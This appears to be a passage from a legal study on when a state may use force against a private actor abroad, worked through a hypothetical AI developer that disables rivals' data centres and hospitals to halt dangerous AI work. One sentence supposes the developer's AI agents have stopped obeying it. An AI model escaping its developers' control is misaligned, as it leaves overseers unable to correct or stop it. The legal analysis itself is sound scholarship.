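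The test comes from the rule that force in self-defence must be necessary. When one state attacks another, the victim state has to consider whether diplomacy or sanctions would be enough. When a private group attacks, the victim state also has to rule out that the host state's own police or army could deal with it. The test therefore does not create a right to use force, and the host state's willingness matters only once the victim state has shown that it suffered an armed attack.

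### From neutral territory to the *Caroline*

Deeks traces the test to the law of neutrality, which governs countries that stay out of a war. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that if a neighbour let a beaten enemy recover on his land and prepare a fresh attack, the other side would have the right to pursue the enemy there. American, British and Canadian military manuals have adopted a similar rule. The *San Remo Manual*, which experts on naval warfare drew up in 1995, is stricter. The warring state must notify the neutral and give it a reasonable time to end the violation, and it may use force only if the threat is serious and immediate and there is no other feasible remedy.

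The rule came to cover private attackers in the nineteenth century. After a rebellion in Upper Canada failed in December 1837, some of the rebels and their American sympathisers occupied Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River. An American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried men and supplies to them from the New York shore. On the night of 29 December a British force crossed the river, boarded the ship at its American mooring, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died.

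Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted that standard in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it. Lawyers usually cite the exchange on when a state may act against an attack that has not yet happened. But the two governments disagreed too about whether the United States had been willing and able to stop the rebels. The British lieutenant governor had told New York's governor what the ship was doing but received no reply, and an American official had admitted that local sympathy for the rebels might make violations hard to prevent. The United States answered that it had laws against private war-making and was trying to enforce them.

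The developer's home state would make much the same argument, and it would have a stronger case. The United States in 1837 had a long frontier to police, whereas a modern government can reach a company's headquarters within hours.

The *Caroline* has limits as a precedent. No treaty banned force between states in 1837, so Britain needed less justification than a state would today. Deeks relies on the common view that Article 51 preserved the older custom by calling self-defence an "inherent" right. Even on that view, the two governments never agreed on the relevant question of whether the American effort had been good enough.

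### Deeks's factors and the Bethlehem principles

Governments cited the test for decades without explaining what it required. Deeks collected 39 cases, the earliest from 1817, in which a state used force against a private group or a third state on another state's territory without that state's consent. She used the intervening states' explanations to work out what a victim state ought to consider.

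The victim state should first seek the host state's consent or propose a joint operation. In 1877 the American secretary of war told General Sherman to invite Mexican officials to cooperate against raiders crossing into Texas. If the host declines, the victim should ask it to deal with the group on its own and give it adequate time. The victim must also reasonably assess how much control the host has over the area and whether its forces can deal with the group, and it must consider whether any plan the host proposes would work. A host that has kept its past promises deserves more patience than one that has broken them. All of these judgments depend on the threat. A victim that has lost hundreds of people and expects another attack next week can reasonably demand more of the host.

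Deeks applied this list to Colombia's 2008 bombing of a FARC guerrilla camp just inside Ecuador, which killed the FARC's second-in-command. Ecuador had not consented, and the Organization of American States condemned Colombia without addressing the usual arguments about self-defence.

She concedes that the factors favour victim states, because they come mostly from what intervening states said in their own defence. She found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation, though she also found none in which a state rejected the test. The factors are therefore a proposal for what the test should mean.

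In the same year Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against non-state actors, which he did not present as settled law. Under his principles, a victim state normally needs the host state's consent to use force on its territory. It may act without consent if it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that the host is colluding with the group, or is otherwise unwilling or unable to restrain it, and that no other effective means of protection is available. A host that refuses to agree to a reasonable and effective plan of action counts as unwilling.

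That last principle would help a struck state, which could propose that the home state seal the developer's premises, take over its cloud accounts and admit foreign inspectors. But the home state should be able to refuse the inspectors without being considered unwilling, provided that its own measures would prevent another strike. Otherwise the struck state could propose a plan that no government would accept and treat the refusal as permission to attack.

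### What governments have done

The test has met the least resistance where the host state had visibly lost control. In 1996 Turkey told the Security Council that Iraq could not exercise its authority in the north of the country, so Turkey could neither ask Baghdad to meet its obligations nor hold anyone else there responsible. Turkey sent forces against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and the Council did not condemn it.

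The use of force in Syria prompted the most statements on the test. In September 2014 the United States began bombing Daesh there without the Syrian government's consent. It wrote to the Council that states must be able to defend themselves when the government where the threat is located is unwilling or unable to prevent attacks from its territory. Canada used similar words in March 2015 and Australia in September. Other members of the coalition were more careful. Germany, in December 2015, and Belgium, in June 2016, relied on Daesh's occupation of part of Syria, over which the government did not then exercise effective control. Both cited Resolution 2249, in which the Council had recognised Daesh's control of territory. David Cameron, the British prime minister, used the phrase "unwilling or unable" in public, but Brunnée and Toope did not find it in any of three British letters to the Council.

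The difference in wording would matter a great deal to the developer's home state. Under the American formula, an attacked state could argue that the home state was unwilling to address the threat. It could not use the German formula, because no AI company occupies part of a country.

Victim states have had more difficulty justifying force when the host state had a functioning government. In 2002 Russia bombed Chechen fighters in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, saying that Georgia could not restore order there. Georgia listed the measures it was taking, and the United States criticised the bombing although it had used the same test. The United States gave Pakistan no advance notice of the May 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden there, apparently for fear that someone would warn him. Pakistan objected to what it called an "unauthorized unilateral action".

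Israel has invoked the test since the 1970s, mostly about Lebanon. In 1996 it told the UN Security Council that it had asked Lebanon and Syria to restrain Hezbollah and had allowed ample time for diplomacy. In 2006 it told the Council that Lebanon had given up control of its southern region. Its most instructive case is from 9 September 2025, when Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha, Qatar, where Hamas leaders were meeting during ceasefire negotiations. The strike killed several Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. Prime Minister Netanyahu said the next day that countries harbouring terrorists should expel them or bring them to justice, and that Israel would act if they did not.

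Israel accused a rich and orderly state of being unwilling to act, and the accusation was badly received. Two days after the strike, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it in a joint statement that supported Qatar's sovereignty but did not name Israel. Netanyahu apologised to Qatar's prime minister at the end of the month. Qatar was mediating in the war and is an American ally, so the reaction had political as well as legal causes, but it is still the closest guide to how governments would receive an air strike on a company in a well-run country.

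Pakistan's strikes in Afghanistan show how such an operation can lead to fighting between the two states. In February 2026 Pakistan bombed what it called militant camps there after a series of attacks in Pakistan. It said it had repeatedly urged the Taliban government to stop the Pakistani Taliban, a separate armed group, from using Afghan territory, and that the government had taken no real action. The Afghan government called the raids a violation of its sovereignty and retaliated. Within days Pakistan was also bombing the Afghan government's own forces.

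### How many states accept the test

Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, classified the positions of 26 states on the test. Two years later, Brunnée and Toope did their own count and thought the survey had overstated support for it.

| Position | Survey of October 2016 | Recount of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | Australia, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Israel, Turkey, United States |
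| Implied or equivocal support | Belgium, Iran, South Africa | United Kingdom |
| Unclear | Nine states | Canada, Russia |
| Support for a narrower rule | Not counted separately | Belgium, Germany |
| Objection | Cuba, Ecuador, Syria, Venezuela | The 120 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, in general terms |

The other 167 members of the UN do not appear in the survey. Supporters of the test tend to read silence as acceptance, particularly about Syria, where few governments wished to defend Daesh. Opponents point to the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes well over half of the UN's members and repeated at its 2016 summit that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". That statement does not mention the test but is hard to reconcile with it.

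In February 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of Security Council members and other states, known as an Arria-formula meeting, on self-defence against non-state actors. The United States and Australia defended their position. Mexico and Brazil opposed a wider reading of Article 51, and China said that a state needs another state's consent to use force against terrorists on that state's territory. India said that the right of self-defence does not depend on who carried out the attack. But in the situation it described, the host was both unwilling to act and actively supporting the group, which comes close to requiring that a state be involved.

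According to Brunnée and Toope, no African state had engaged with the test by 2018 except through the Non-Aligned Movement. The African Union's 2024 position on cyberspace partly fills that gap. It requires a state to be behind any armed attack, which rules out the test. Given these figures, the test is not settled custom. A small group of militarily active states claim it as a right, and other states have been most willing to tolerate it where a government had lost control of part of its territory.

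### Objections and replies

Critics first object that the test has thin support. The legal scholar Noam Lubell replies that the test is an extra restriction on states that already have a right of self-defence, because before using force they must check whether the host state will act. In his view, it was never meant to be a new right that needs its own proof in custom.

Brunnée and Toope agree that the test belongs under necessity, but they deny that it is harmless. Traditionally, a host state that failed to prevent an attack by private people owed reparation and faced countermeasures without force. Under the test, it can be bombed for the same failure, even though the attack is not attributed to it. Which side is right depends on whether a private group can commit an armed attack. If it can, Lubell's restriction is better than none. Otherwise, an attack not attributed to a state gives rise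 to no right of self-defence for the test to restrict. Brunnée and Toope also note that governments tend to write that states "must" be able to defend themselves in this way, which reads more like an argument for a rule than a statement of one.

Critics also object that the terms are undefined and that the state about to attack decides whether they apply. The blog post *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2011) criticised Deeks's article before it was in print. Deeks shares part of this concern, which is why she proposed the factors, but she adds that every claim of self-defence begins with the victim's own judgment. The host state can influence that judgment by supplying information or by acting, and the Security Council can review it afterwards.

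The factors help with the vagueness but do less about the bias, because a permanent member can veto any finding by the Security Council. If the developer's home state or a struck state were a permanent member, the Council would probably not settle whether the home state had done enough.

The hardest objection to the test concerns the innocent host state. Just Security asked what happens to the host's right not to have force used on its territory, and to its own right of self-defence against the intervening state. There is a partial answer for an unwilling host, since a government that could stop an attack but refuses has breached its own duty and has a weaker claim against intervention. A host that is merely unable has done nothing wrong. One scholarly suggestion is that in this case both states have equal rights and the law favours neither, which gives little guidance to the forces of either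 state.

The law of neutrality does not fill the gap either, because it developed for wars between states, and critics dispute its extension to private groups in peacetime. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, turn to private law, noting that the debate has so far rested mainly on the international law of self-defence. In many legal systems, a person may damage a neighbour's property to escape a serious danger but has to pay for the damage. A similar rule between states would explain how an entry could be lawful and still require compensation to the host, but it would not settle whether the host's soldiers may fire on the entering forces.

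Critics also say the test favours strong states. Commentators cited by Brunnée and Toope say it has been applied only to countries in the Global South. Some compare it to the nineteenth-century "standard of civilisation", by which European governments gave other states a lesser legal status because of how they were organised internally. A weak but cooperative government must either consent to foreign operations or face them without its consent. Deeks replies that governments which use the test must expect others to use it against them.

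A strike by an AI developer would test that reply, because the countries with companies capable of one are mostly rich and well armed. The United States has been the most prominent supporter of the "unwilling or unable" test and is home to several of the leading developers. If one of them disabled hospitals abroad and Washington refused to act, the struck states could cite the American letter of September 2014 to justify using force, but few would dare to bomb an American company even if the law allowed it.

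### Whether an advanced state can be "unable"

A home state that can send police to the developer's offices and cut off the electricity is not unable in the usual sense. But most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted the test for cyber attacks and gave a lack of expertise or technology as an example of inability. So a state that was attacked might argue that even a rich government was unable because it could not control the developer's systems.

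That argument is weak if the systems run on machines in the home state. The police do not need to understand software to cut power to the building that runs it. Even if the agents had stopped obeying their developer, the home state could still destroy the hardware, and more safely than a foreign air force could. If the struck state had something the home state lacked, such as knowledge of a flaw in the agents' code, it should offer it. A home state that refused the offer and had no other solution would begin to look unwilling.

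The position changes if copies of the system run on rented servers in other countries. *The Geography of Cyber Conflict* (Deeks, 2013) presents a scenario in which the armed group Hezbollah corrupts the Israeli air force's command system through servers in Turkey, and two jets crash. Before disabling those servers, Israel must establish whether Turkey is unwilling or unable to act. Deeks notes that cyber attackers can use infrastructure in far more countries than ordinary attackers can, and that victims may not know who is behind the attack. The developer's announcement removes much of the doubt about who is responsible, but the location of the servers still matters. If the servers were in five countries, each country would be the host state for those on its territory. The home state's inability to reach them would not justify using force on its own territory, which would not stop the copies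 running abroad either.

The struck state's best argument is that the home state, though able to stop the attack, cannot do so in time. Suppose the developer's code is shutting down hospital systems in one city after another, and the home state needs two days to get a warrant and take control of the company's computers. Deeks accepts that a victim may have to respond at once, possibly without asking the host, if the group has already launched another attack. On that reasoning, the struck state could disable the servers directing the operation. It would have to leave the rest to the home state once officials there had taken control, and it would have no case for using force if it could have protected the hospitals by disconnecting them from the network.

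### When a capable state becomes "unwilling"

A capable home state will rarely be unable to act, so most disputes would concern its willingness. The test is about suppressing a threat, so whether another strike remains possible matters more than whether anyone is punished. A government that arrested nobody but took over the developer's systems and cancelled its staff's access would have dealt with the threat, although it might still breach its separate duty to investigate and punish. Jailing the chief executive would not be enough if forty engineers still had working attack tools.

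Deeks raises the case of a host state that can arrest three quarters of a group but believes it has no legal basis for using force against the rest. The states that were attacked would have to consider what the remaining members could do. The host state has done enough if those members were accountants, but not if they held the passwords.

The clearest case of unwillingness would be a home state that refused to take any step after a request with good evidence, while the developer was still threatening another strike. The state's public praise for the strike would not amount to unwillingness, because ministers can say the developer was right about the danger of AI and still send in the police, whose actions determine whether it can attack again.

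A home state can spend months investigating and still be considered willing if it has contained the threat in the meantime, since complex prosecutions take years even in the best legal systems. A judge might also order the government to return the company's servers or release its managers. The home state would say that its ministers were willing and its courts had stopped them, but other states treat the courts as part of the state. The home state would be in a good position if the ruling set conditions, such as a monitor on the premises, but not if it let the company resume its preparations.

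Refusing extradition does not make a state unwilling if it prosecutes in good faith. Victim states have asked host states to arrest, expel, hand over or attack members of a group, so handing them over is only one way of ending a threat. Many countries do not extradite their own citizens, and several terrorism treaties let a state choose between extradition and prosecution.

The Lockerbie case suggests how governments deal with a refusal when the attack is over. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Scotland and killed 270 people. Libya declined to surrender two suspects, whom the United States and the United Kingdom described as Libyan intelligence agents, and said it would deal with them itself. The two governments did not trust that offer and went to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions in 1992. Libya gave up the suspects seven years later for trial in the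 Netherlands. The two governments responded to the refusal with pressure but not force, although the case was far graver than the developer's outage.

### Asking first and waiting

Virtually every state that has publicly defended such an operation has said it first asked the host state to act. Deeks treats a request as the rule because it ensures that the host knows of the danger and shows the victim state how the host responds. She allows exceptions if the request would be futile or would harm the victim's security, for example because officials might warn the group. The developer's case hardly fits these exceptions, because the company has announced what it did, leaving no secret operation to protect, and a request to a government with working institutions is seldom futile. If the victim state had proof that a particular minister was colluding with the company, it could approach the prime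 minister or the courts instead.

How long the struck state must wait depends on how soon the next attack is likely. Deeks gives no fixed period. In the third variant of the invented case, the developer has threatened to strike again only if somebody rebuilds. If rebuilding takes six months, the home state has most of that time to act, and the struck state can follow its progress throughout. The struck state need not give up rebuilding to satisfy the test, since the developer has no right to demand that. But the struck state could hardly claim in the second week that it had run out of time.

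The home state gets less time to respond when the threat is more sudden. If an engineer told the victim state that the company would attack a hospital network on Friday, it might be reasonable to ask the home state on Wednesday to act by Thursday evening, provided the request included enough detail to do so. The victim state may want to protect its intelligence sources, but the less it shares, the harder it will be to blame the home state for doing nothing.

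### Force against the company, not the country

If the home state fails the test, the struck state may use force on the home state's territory, but only against the developer and not against the government or other companies. Unwillingness alone does not make the home state an attacker. To treat it as one, the struck state would need much stronger evidence that the home state sent the developer or was substantially involved in the strike.

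The distinction would be hard to maintain in practice. The developer's servers might share a building with those of a bank or a government department. The home state might post soldiers at the company's gates, and it would regard a foreign raid as an armed attack on itself. Deeks warns that a host state that considers an intervention unlawful may respond with force. The victim state's dispute with a company would then become a fight with the home state's army.

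## Self-defence or reprisal: force after the strike has ended

A state that has suffered a grave enough attack may use force only for a defensive purpose, even if the developer's home state refuses to act. Retaliation, which politicians often promise after an attack, is not a legal ground for force. Self-defence has to repel an attack under way or avert one about to happen. Force that punishes an attacker after the event, or makes an example of it, is an armed reprisal.

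### How armed reprisals became unlawful

Before 1945 international law allowed armed reprisals under certain conditions. The usual authority is an arbitration between Portugal and Germany. In October 1914, before the two countries were at war, Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, a frontier post in Angola, killed three Germans after a misunderstanding. German troops then destroyed several Portuguese posts. The arbitrators held in 1928 that a reprisal was lawful only if the other state had broken the law and failed to satisfy a demand for redress, and the response was not excessive. Germany had met none of these conditions.

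The UN Charter's ban on force covers reprisals, as the Security Council confirmed in 1964. On 28 March that year, British aircraft attacked Harib in Yemen after raids from Yemen on a neighbouring federation under British protection. Britain told the Council that it accepted the ban on reprisals but that its attack was defensive. In *Resolution 188 (1964)*, the Council condemned reprisals as "incompatible with the purposes and principles of the United Nations" and deplored the British action. Nine members voted for the resolution, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained.

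The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) made the ban a general rule, under which states have a "duty to refrain from acts of reprisal involving the use of force". Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves, but the International Court of Justice has relied on this one as evidence of customary law.

Governments therefore almost never admit to an armed reprisal. Like Britain in 1964, they say they acted to prevent the next attack. Others then have to use the need for force, its scale and its timing to judge whether that is true.

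### Necessity, proportionality and immediacy

These conditions come from custom and do not appear in Article 51. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies them to cyber operations. Rule 72 requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Under Rule 73, the right arises when an armed attack occurs or is imminent, and the response must also meet a requirement of immediacy.

Force in self-defence is necessary only if a state has no other reasonable way to halt, repel or prevent the attack, as O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*. A state can often stop a cyber attack by other means. Force is unnecessary if firewalls can reliably stop the attack, or if engineers can patch the flaw that let the attacker in. A state may also be able to disrupt the attacker's systems with cyber operations too mild to count as force.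 A state that could keep the developer out with a week of repairs could not justify bombing it as self-defence.

Lawyers can measure proportionality against the harm the attack did or against the force needed to stop it. The Tallinn experts chose the second measure, so a defender may use more or less force than the attacker did, and may answer a cyber attack with conventional weapons. Suppose the developer's strike killed 200 people, and the developer could repeat it only from one server hall. On the experts' view, the struck state may destroy the hall but may not go on to inflict losses equal to its own. Australia's government says a response must be proportionate in scope, scale and duration, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of official positions.

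Immediacy concerns the time between the attack and the response. The Tallinn experts allow a state time to identify its attacker and prepare a response, which can take weeks after a cyber attack. The developer's announcement makes the attacker quicker to identify, so the state would find a long delay harder to explain.

### The *Oil Platforms* case

The Court examined these conditions most closely in a dispute from the last years of the Iran–Iraq war, when both sides were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American destroyers approached two Iranian oil platforms and warned the staff of the first by radio. The crews abandoned both platforms before the Americans shelled them and set explosives. On 14 April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship,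 the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors. Four days later the United States attacked two more groups of platforms as part of a wider operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. It reported both responses to the Security Council as self-defence.

The International Court of Justice (2003) placed the burden of proof on the United States, so the American claim failed if the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile, but the Court did not have to decide which country had. Iran's president had threatened three months earlier to attack the United States if it did not leave the region, but the Court held that this did not prove who carried out a later attack. Searchers had also found mines with Iranian serial numbers near the place where the mine exploded, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

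The developer's announcement would meet much of this burden for the first strike, but its threat would be weaker evidence that it had carried out a second. If somebody anonymously disabled a rebuilt data centre six months later, the struck state would need further evidence that the developer had done it, since a rival or a foreign intelligence service could be exploiting the threat.

The Court also rejected an American request for some discretion in judging what was necessary, describing the requirement as "strict and objective". The United States defended its choice of target by saying that the platforms gathered intelligence on passing ships and served as bases for attacks by helicopter and small boat. The Court was not convinced, noting that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but that there was no evidence it had ever complained about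 military activity on the platforms. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity" that was not in the original plan.

The Court thought the 1987 raid might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. It found the 1988 attack disproportionate because it compared the whole operation, including the attacks on frigates, with the damage to one warship that had neither sunk nor lost any of its crew.

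*U.S. attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justifiable as self defence* (Bekker, 2003) reports that the judges ruled by 14 votes to two. They found that the attacks were unlawful uses of force but had not breached the 1955 commercial treaty under which Iran was suing, so Iran received no compensation. The treaty was the only basis for the Court's jurisdiction, and some lawyers therefore think the Court should not have discussed self-defence at such length. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a scholarly commentary, adds that the Court handled the subject inadequately. The criticism reduces the weight of the judgment, but a government planning a strike would be unwise to ignore what the Court said about targets.

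### After a single deadly strike

In the second variant of the invented case, people have died and the hardware is beyond repair, but the developer's code has finished running and the company has threatened nothing more. There appears to be no attack left to repel. If the struck state bombed the company the following week, it would save no servers or patients and would be carrying out a reprisal.

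The struck state's best reply is that the attack is not over. The Tallinn experts let a state treat a first wave of operations as the start of a campaign if it can reasonably conclude that more will follow. Otherwise, they warn, further force may be mere retaliation. Even if the developer has not threatened another attack, it has shown that it can disable data centres and has said that it regards its rivals' work as dangerous. The rivals' customers still want AI, so the rivals will probably rebuild, which would give the developer the same motive again. This argument is serious, but it weakens quickly once the home state's police have taken over the developer's systems or the struck state has repaired the flaw.

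Critics say the rule favours attackers who finish quickly, because a state may lawfully counter-attack an invader whose troops are still on its soil but not a saboteur whose attack ended within minutes. Defenders of the rule usually reply that victims left to decide for themselves when to punish would often start longer fights, and that prosecution, compensation and sanctions remain available.

Governments have sometimes been more lenient than the doctrine. In June 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service, which it blamed for a failed plot to kill former President Bush in Kuwait that April. The plot was already over, but the United States said it was deterring further attacks, and most members of the Security Council supported the strike or did not criticise it. A state that has been attacked could cite this episode, although Iraq had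 very little diplomatic support at the time.

### A promise to strike again

If a developer threatens to attack any rebuilt centre, the struck state faces a future danger, unlike in the second variant. The threatened attack would have to be grave enough to count as an armed attack, so a threat of another outage might not be enough. If the developer threatens a deadly strike, the state may argue that it can act beforehand because an attack is imminent.

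Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers conclude that a state must always wait for the attack. Most governments that have addressed the point accept some right to act earlier, but they disagree about how much earlier. The strict test comes from the exchange over the *Caroline*, which required a need for self-defence that left no time for deliberation. The broad test depends less on how soon the attack is expected. Most of the Tallinn experts would let a state act when the attacker is clearly committed to an attack and the state would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia's attorney-general adopted almost the same formula in 2017.

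A still wider claim, preventive self-defence, would cover dangers that have not yet emerged. Few governments accept it. Brazil recognises self-defence against an imminent attack but finds no basis for preventive self-defence in the Charter or custom, according to a statement collected in CCDCOE's *Self defence*. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that might one day have helped Iraq make a weapon. The developer's reason for attacking its rivals is also preventive, so a struck state that relied on this doctrine would be using the same justification.

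| View | The developer has issued its warning, and rebuilding will take six months | A rebuilt centre is about to open, and the developer is preparing to launch |
|---|---|---|
| No force until an attack has begun | No right to act | No right until the launch |
| Strict test of imminence | No right to act | A right just before the launch, if nothing else would stop it |
| Broad test (last chance to defend) | Probably no right, since better chances remain | A right, if waiting any longer would make defence ineffective |
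| Preventive self-defence | A right to act at once | A right to act |

Under the strict test, a state must wait until an attack is about to begin, which may leave it no time to stop a cyber attack. Troops massing at a border are visible for days, but code can run in seconds. Australia has said that the speed and possible concealment of cyber activity raise new challenges for the established principles. Concealment also makes the broad test easier to abuse, because a government that cannot see any preparations can only guess whether this is its last chance to act.

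Suppose the developer has planted a program in the struck state's networks that will wreck any new centre when it connects. The Tallinn experts compared such a program to a naval mine, and would treat the attack as imminent if its trigger conditions are likely to occur. If the program needs a command to start, the attack is imminent only if the developer has decided to send it. But even an imminent attack does not make force necessary. Engineers who find the program can delete it, which would protect the centre better than firing a missile at the company's offices.

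The closest recent parallel to a declared intention to attack again comes from the war in Gaza. Kreß (2025) recounts in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond* that on 1 November 2023 a Hamas spokesman vowed to repeat the attack of 7 October, promising "a second, a third, a fourth". Israel's foreign ministry claimed a right to deny Hamas the capacity to continue attacking. Kreß tests such a claim by asking whether the state pursued a legitimate defensive goal, whether force was necessary to reach it, and whether the force remained proportionate to it.

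Israel did not rely on the vow alone. Hamas fighters were inside Israel for almost three days, and by the Israeli military's count 12,000 rockets had followed by December. The developer, by contrast, would have stopped after one strike and made its next one conditional. Kreß also notes that neither the Security Council, the General Assembly nor the Court has taken a position on the legality of Israel's resort to force. The case offers an argument about denying an enemy the capacity to attack, but there is no ruling on how far that argument extends.

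### What the struck state could hit

Defensive force must serve a defensive purpose, which limits the choice of targets. O'Meara concludes that a state must direct such force at the source of the attack and at military targets connected with that attack. These limits apply in addition to the targeting rules of the law of armed conflict.

The most plausible targets are the developer's attack servers and the systems that control them. A struck state might also want to destroy the centres where the developer trains its own models, so that the company does not gain a lead from its crime, but this would be a reprisal unless those centres also support the next attack. On the choice of weapon, O'Meara warns that a self-replicating worm may spread beyond the attacker's systems, and would then on its face fail the test of necessity.

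The developer's staff are civilians. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows officials to kill only to protect life from an imminent threat, and only if lesser force would not be enough. Many lawyers think that force by one state on another's territory without consent itself starts an armed conflict, even when the target is private. The law of armed conflict would then forbid attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who is launching an attack on a hospital network might lose this protection for as long as the attack lasts, but the chief executive at home and the cleaners in the server hall would keep it.

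A warning could reduce the danger to the staff, as it did on the oil platforms. It would also give the company time to launch its code or move it elsewhere, so the struck state would have to weigh the lives in the building against those in its hospitals. If the state could disable the servers remotely without hurting anyone, it would struggle to justify an air strike.

Force against the home state's government or army requires a link between that state and the attack. Without one, its ministries and barracks are not the source of the danger, and bombing them would not stop the company. The state's failure to restrain the company does not count as such a link, even though the 1970 declaration forbids states to acquiesce in organised preparations on their territory for terrorist acts abroad that involve force.

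Even if ministers ordered the strike, the victim state's choice of targets would be limited. It could attack the cyber unit that worked with the company or the command centre that directed the operation, but if it sank a warship on the other side of the world, it would have to explain separately how that helped to prevent another strike. In 1993 the United States could at least say that it had fired at the agency it accused of the plot.

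### An honest mistake

A struck state might act on a false belief. Suppose the developer announces that ministers approved its attack. The struck state believes this and bombs the home state's cyber command, and it later emerges that the ministers had not known about the developer's attack.

Read literally, Article 51 does not protect a state that mistakenly believes it has been attacked, because it applies only if an armed attack occurs. The Court's judgment on the oil platforms supports this reading, since it left the risk of weak evidence with the state that used force. But governments have shown some sympathy for mistakes made under pressure. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, apparently mistaking it for an attacking fighter, and killed all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that it might not be responsible for acting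 on a mistake of fact, and several governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

The Tallinn experts judge a state's belief by whether it was reasonable on the information available at the time. Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrower excuse, for honest and reasonable mistakes made when reacting on the spot. The difference would matter to the struck state, because a government deciding whether to believe a chief executive usually has days, while a naval officer has minutes to identify an aircraft. The government can ask the home state for an explanation, look for the alleged order and consider whether the company has a motive to lie, such as the obvious one of sharing the blame with ministers.

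The American missile strike on Sudan in 1998 shows how a decision to use force after an attack has ended can go wrong. On 20 August, thirteen days after Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed a privately owned pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. It linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and to an ingredient of nerve gas, partly on the basis of a soil sample. Much of that evidence later looked weak, and the owner never obtained compensation. Officials had time to plan the strike, so a defence limited to split-second reactions would not cover it.

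The home state has attacked nobody, so it may defend itself against the bombing even if the bombing state has a good excuse and sincerely believes that it is acting in self-defence too. Under the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, an excuse that removes the wrongfulness of an act leaves open whether the state should pay for the damage. The *Vincennes* settlement suggests that the bombing state would come under pressure to pay.

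### Law and conduct

A weak legal case does not prevent retaliation. Since September 2025 the American military has been attacking boats that it says carry drugs for criminal groups the United States has designated as terrorist. According to *Killing "narco-terrorists" at sea* (Saul, 2026), the attacks had reportedly hit 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people within a year. The United States defends them as national self-defence and as lawful under the rules of armed conflict. Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, rejects both justifications and calls the attacks serial extrajudicial killings.

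Saul's findings do not bind any government, but the episode is close to the invented case because a state is using military force against private actors whom it could treat as criminals. Saul describes the tactic as a departure from the earlier practice of stopping boats and enforcing the law. A struck state could likewise put the developer on its list of terrorist organisations. The listing would give the state new powers under its own law, but it would not turn a finished strike into a continuing one or make an engineer a lawful target.

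The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a second example. In March, the United States sent the Security Council a letter under Article 51 to justify its attack. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the letter fails to identify a legal basis. States have to report measures of self-defence to the Council, but reporting them does not make them lawful.

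Courts rarely rule quickly enough to prevent such operations. Iran waited eleven years for a ruling on its complaint about the oil platforms, which it brought in November 1992, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003).

The American examples are a poor guide to what a weaker government would do, because the developer's home state could probably strike back, unlike drug smugglers in small boats. The struck state would be most tempted to retaliate if it were stronger than the developer's home state, and its lawyers would probably describe the operation as preventing a second strike, whether or not the developer had threatened one.

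## Lawful responses without force: countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A state that has been attacked but has no right to use force can still put pressure on the developer and its home state through retorsion and countermeasures. In a few emergencies, the plea of necessity may excuse the breach of an obligation owed to a country that has done nothing wrong.

### Retorsion

Governments usually answer serious cyber operations with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in its presidential election. No state has a duty to keep receiving another's diplomats, so the United States did not have to prove that Russia had broken the law.

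States can also aim retorsion at a company. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on a list of firms that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software to Americans. Neither step depended on finding Israel or Russia responsible. The struck states could likewise shut the developer's products out of their markets, refuse visas to its managers and forbid their own firms to sell it chips. Losing several large markets at once might hurt a company that sells worldwide more than any measure against its government would.

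A state that has promised in a treaty to open its market to foreign computer services breaks that promise if it excludes the developer, unless an exception applies. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow members to protect their essential security in an "emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A state could easily show one if its hospitals had failed, but it might have trouble if it had only lost three weeks of AI training.

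### What a countermeasure requires

An attacked state might want to ground the home state's airlines even though a treaty gives them landing rights. Doing so would breach the treaty, so the state would have to rely on Article 22 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, which covers countermeasures. Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions. Rules 20 to 25 of the Tallinn Manual apply these conditions to cyber operations with little change, and a state may respond to a cyber wrong with a non-cyber measure.

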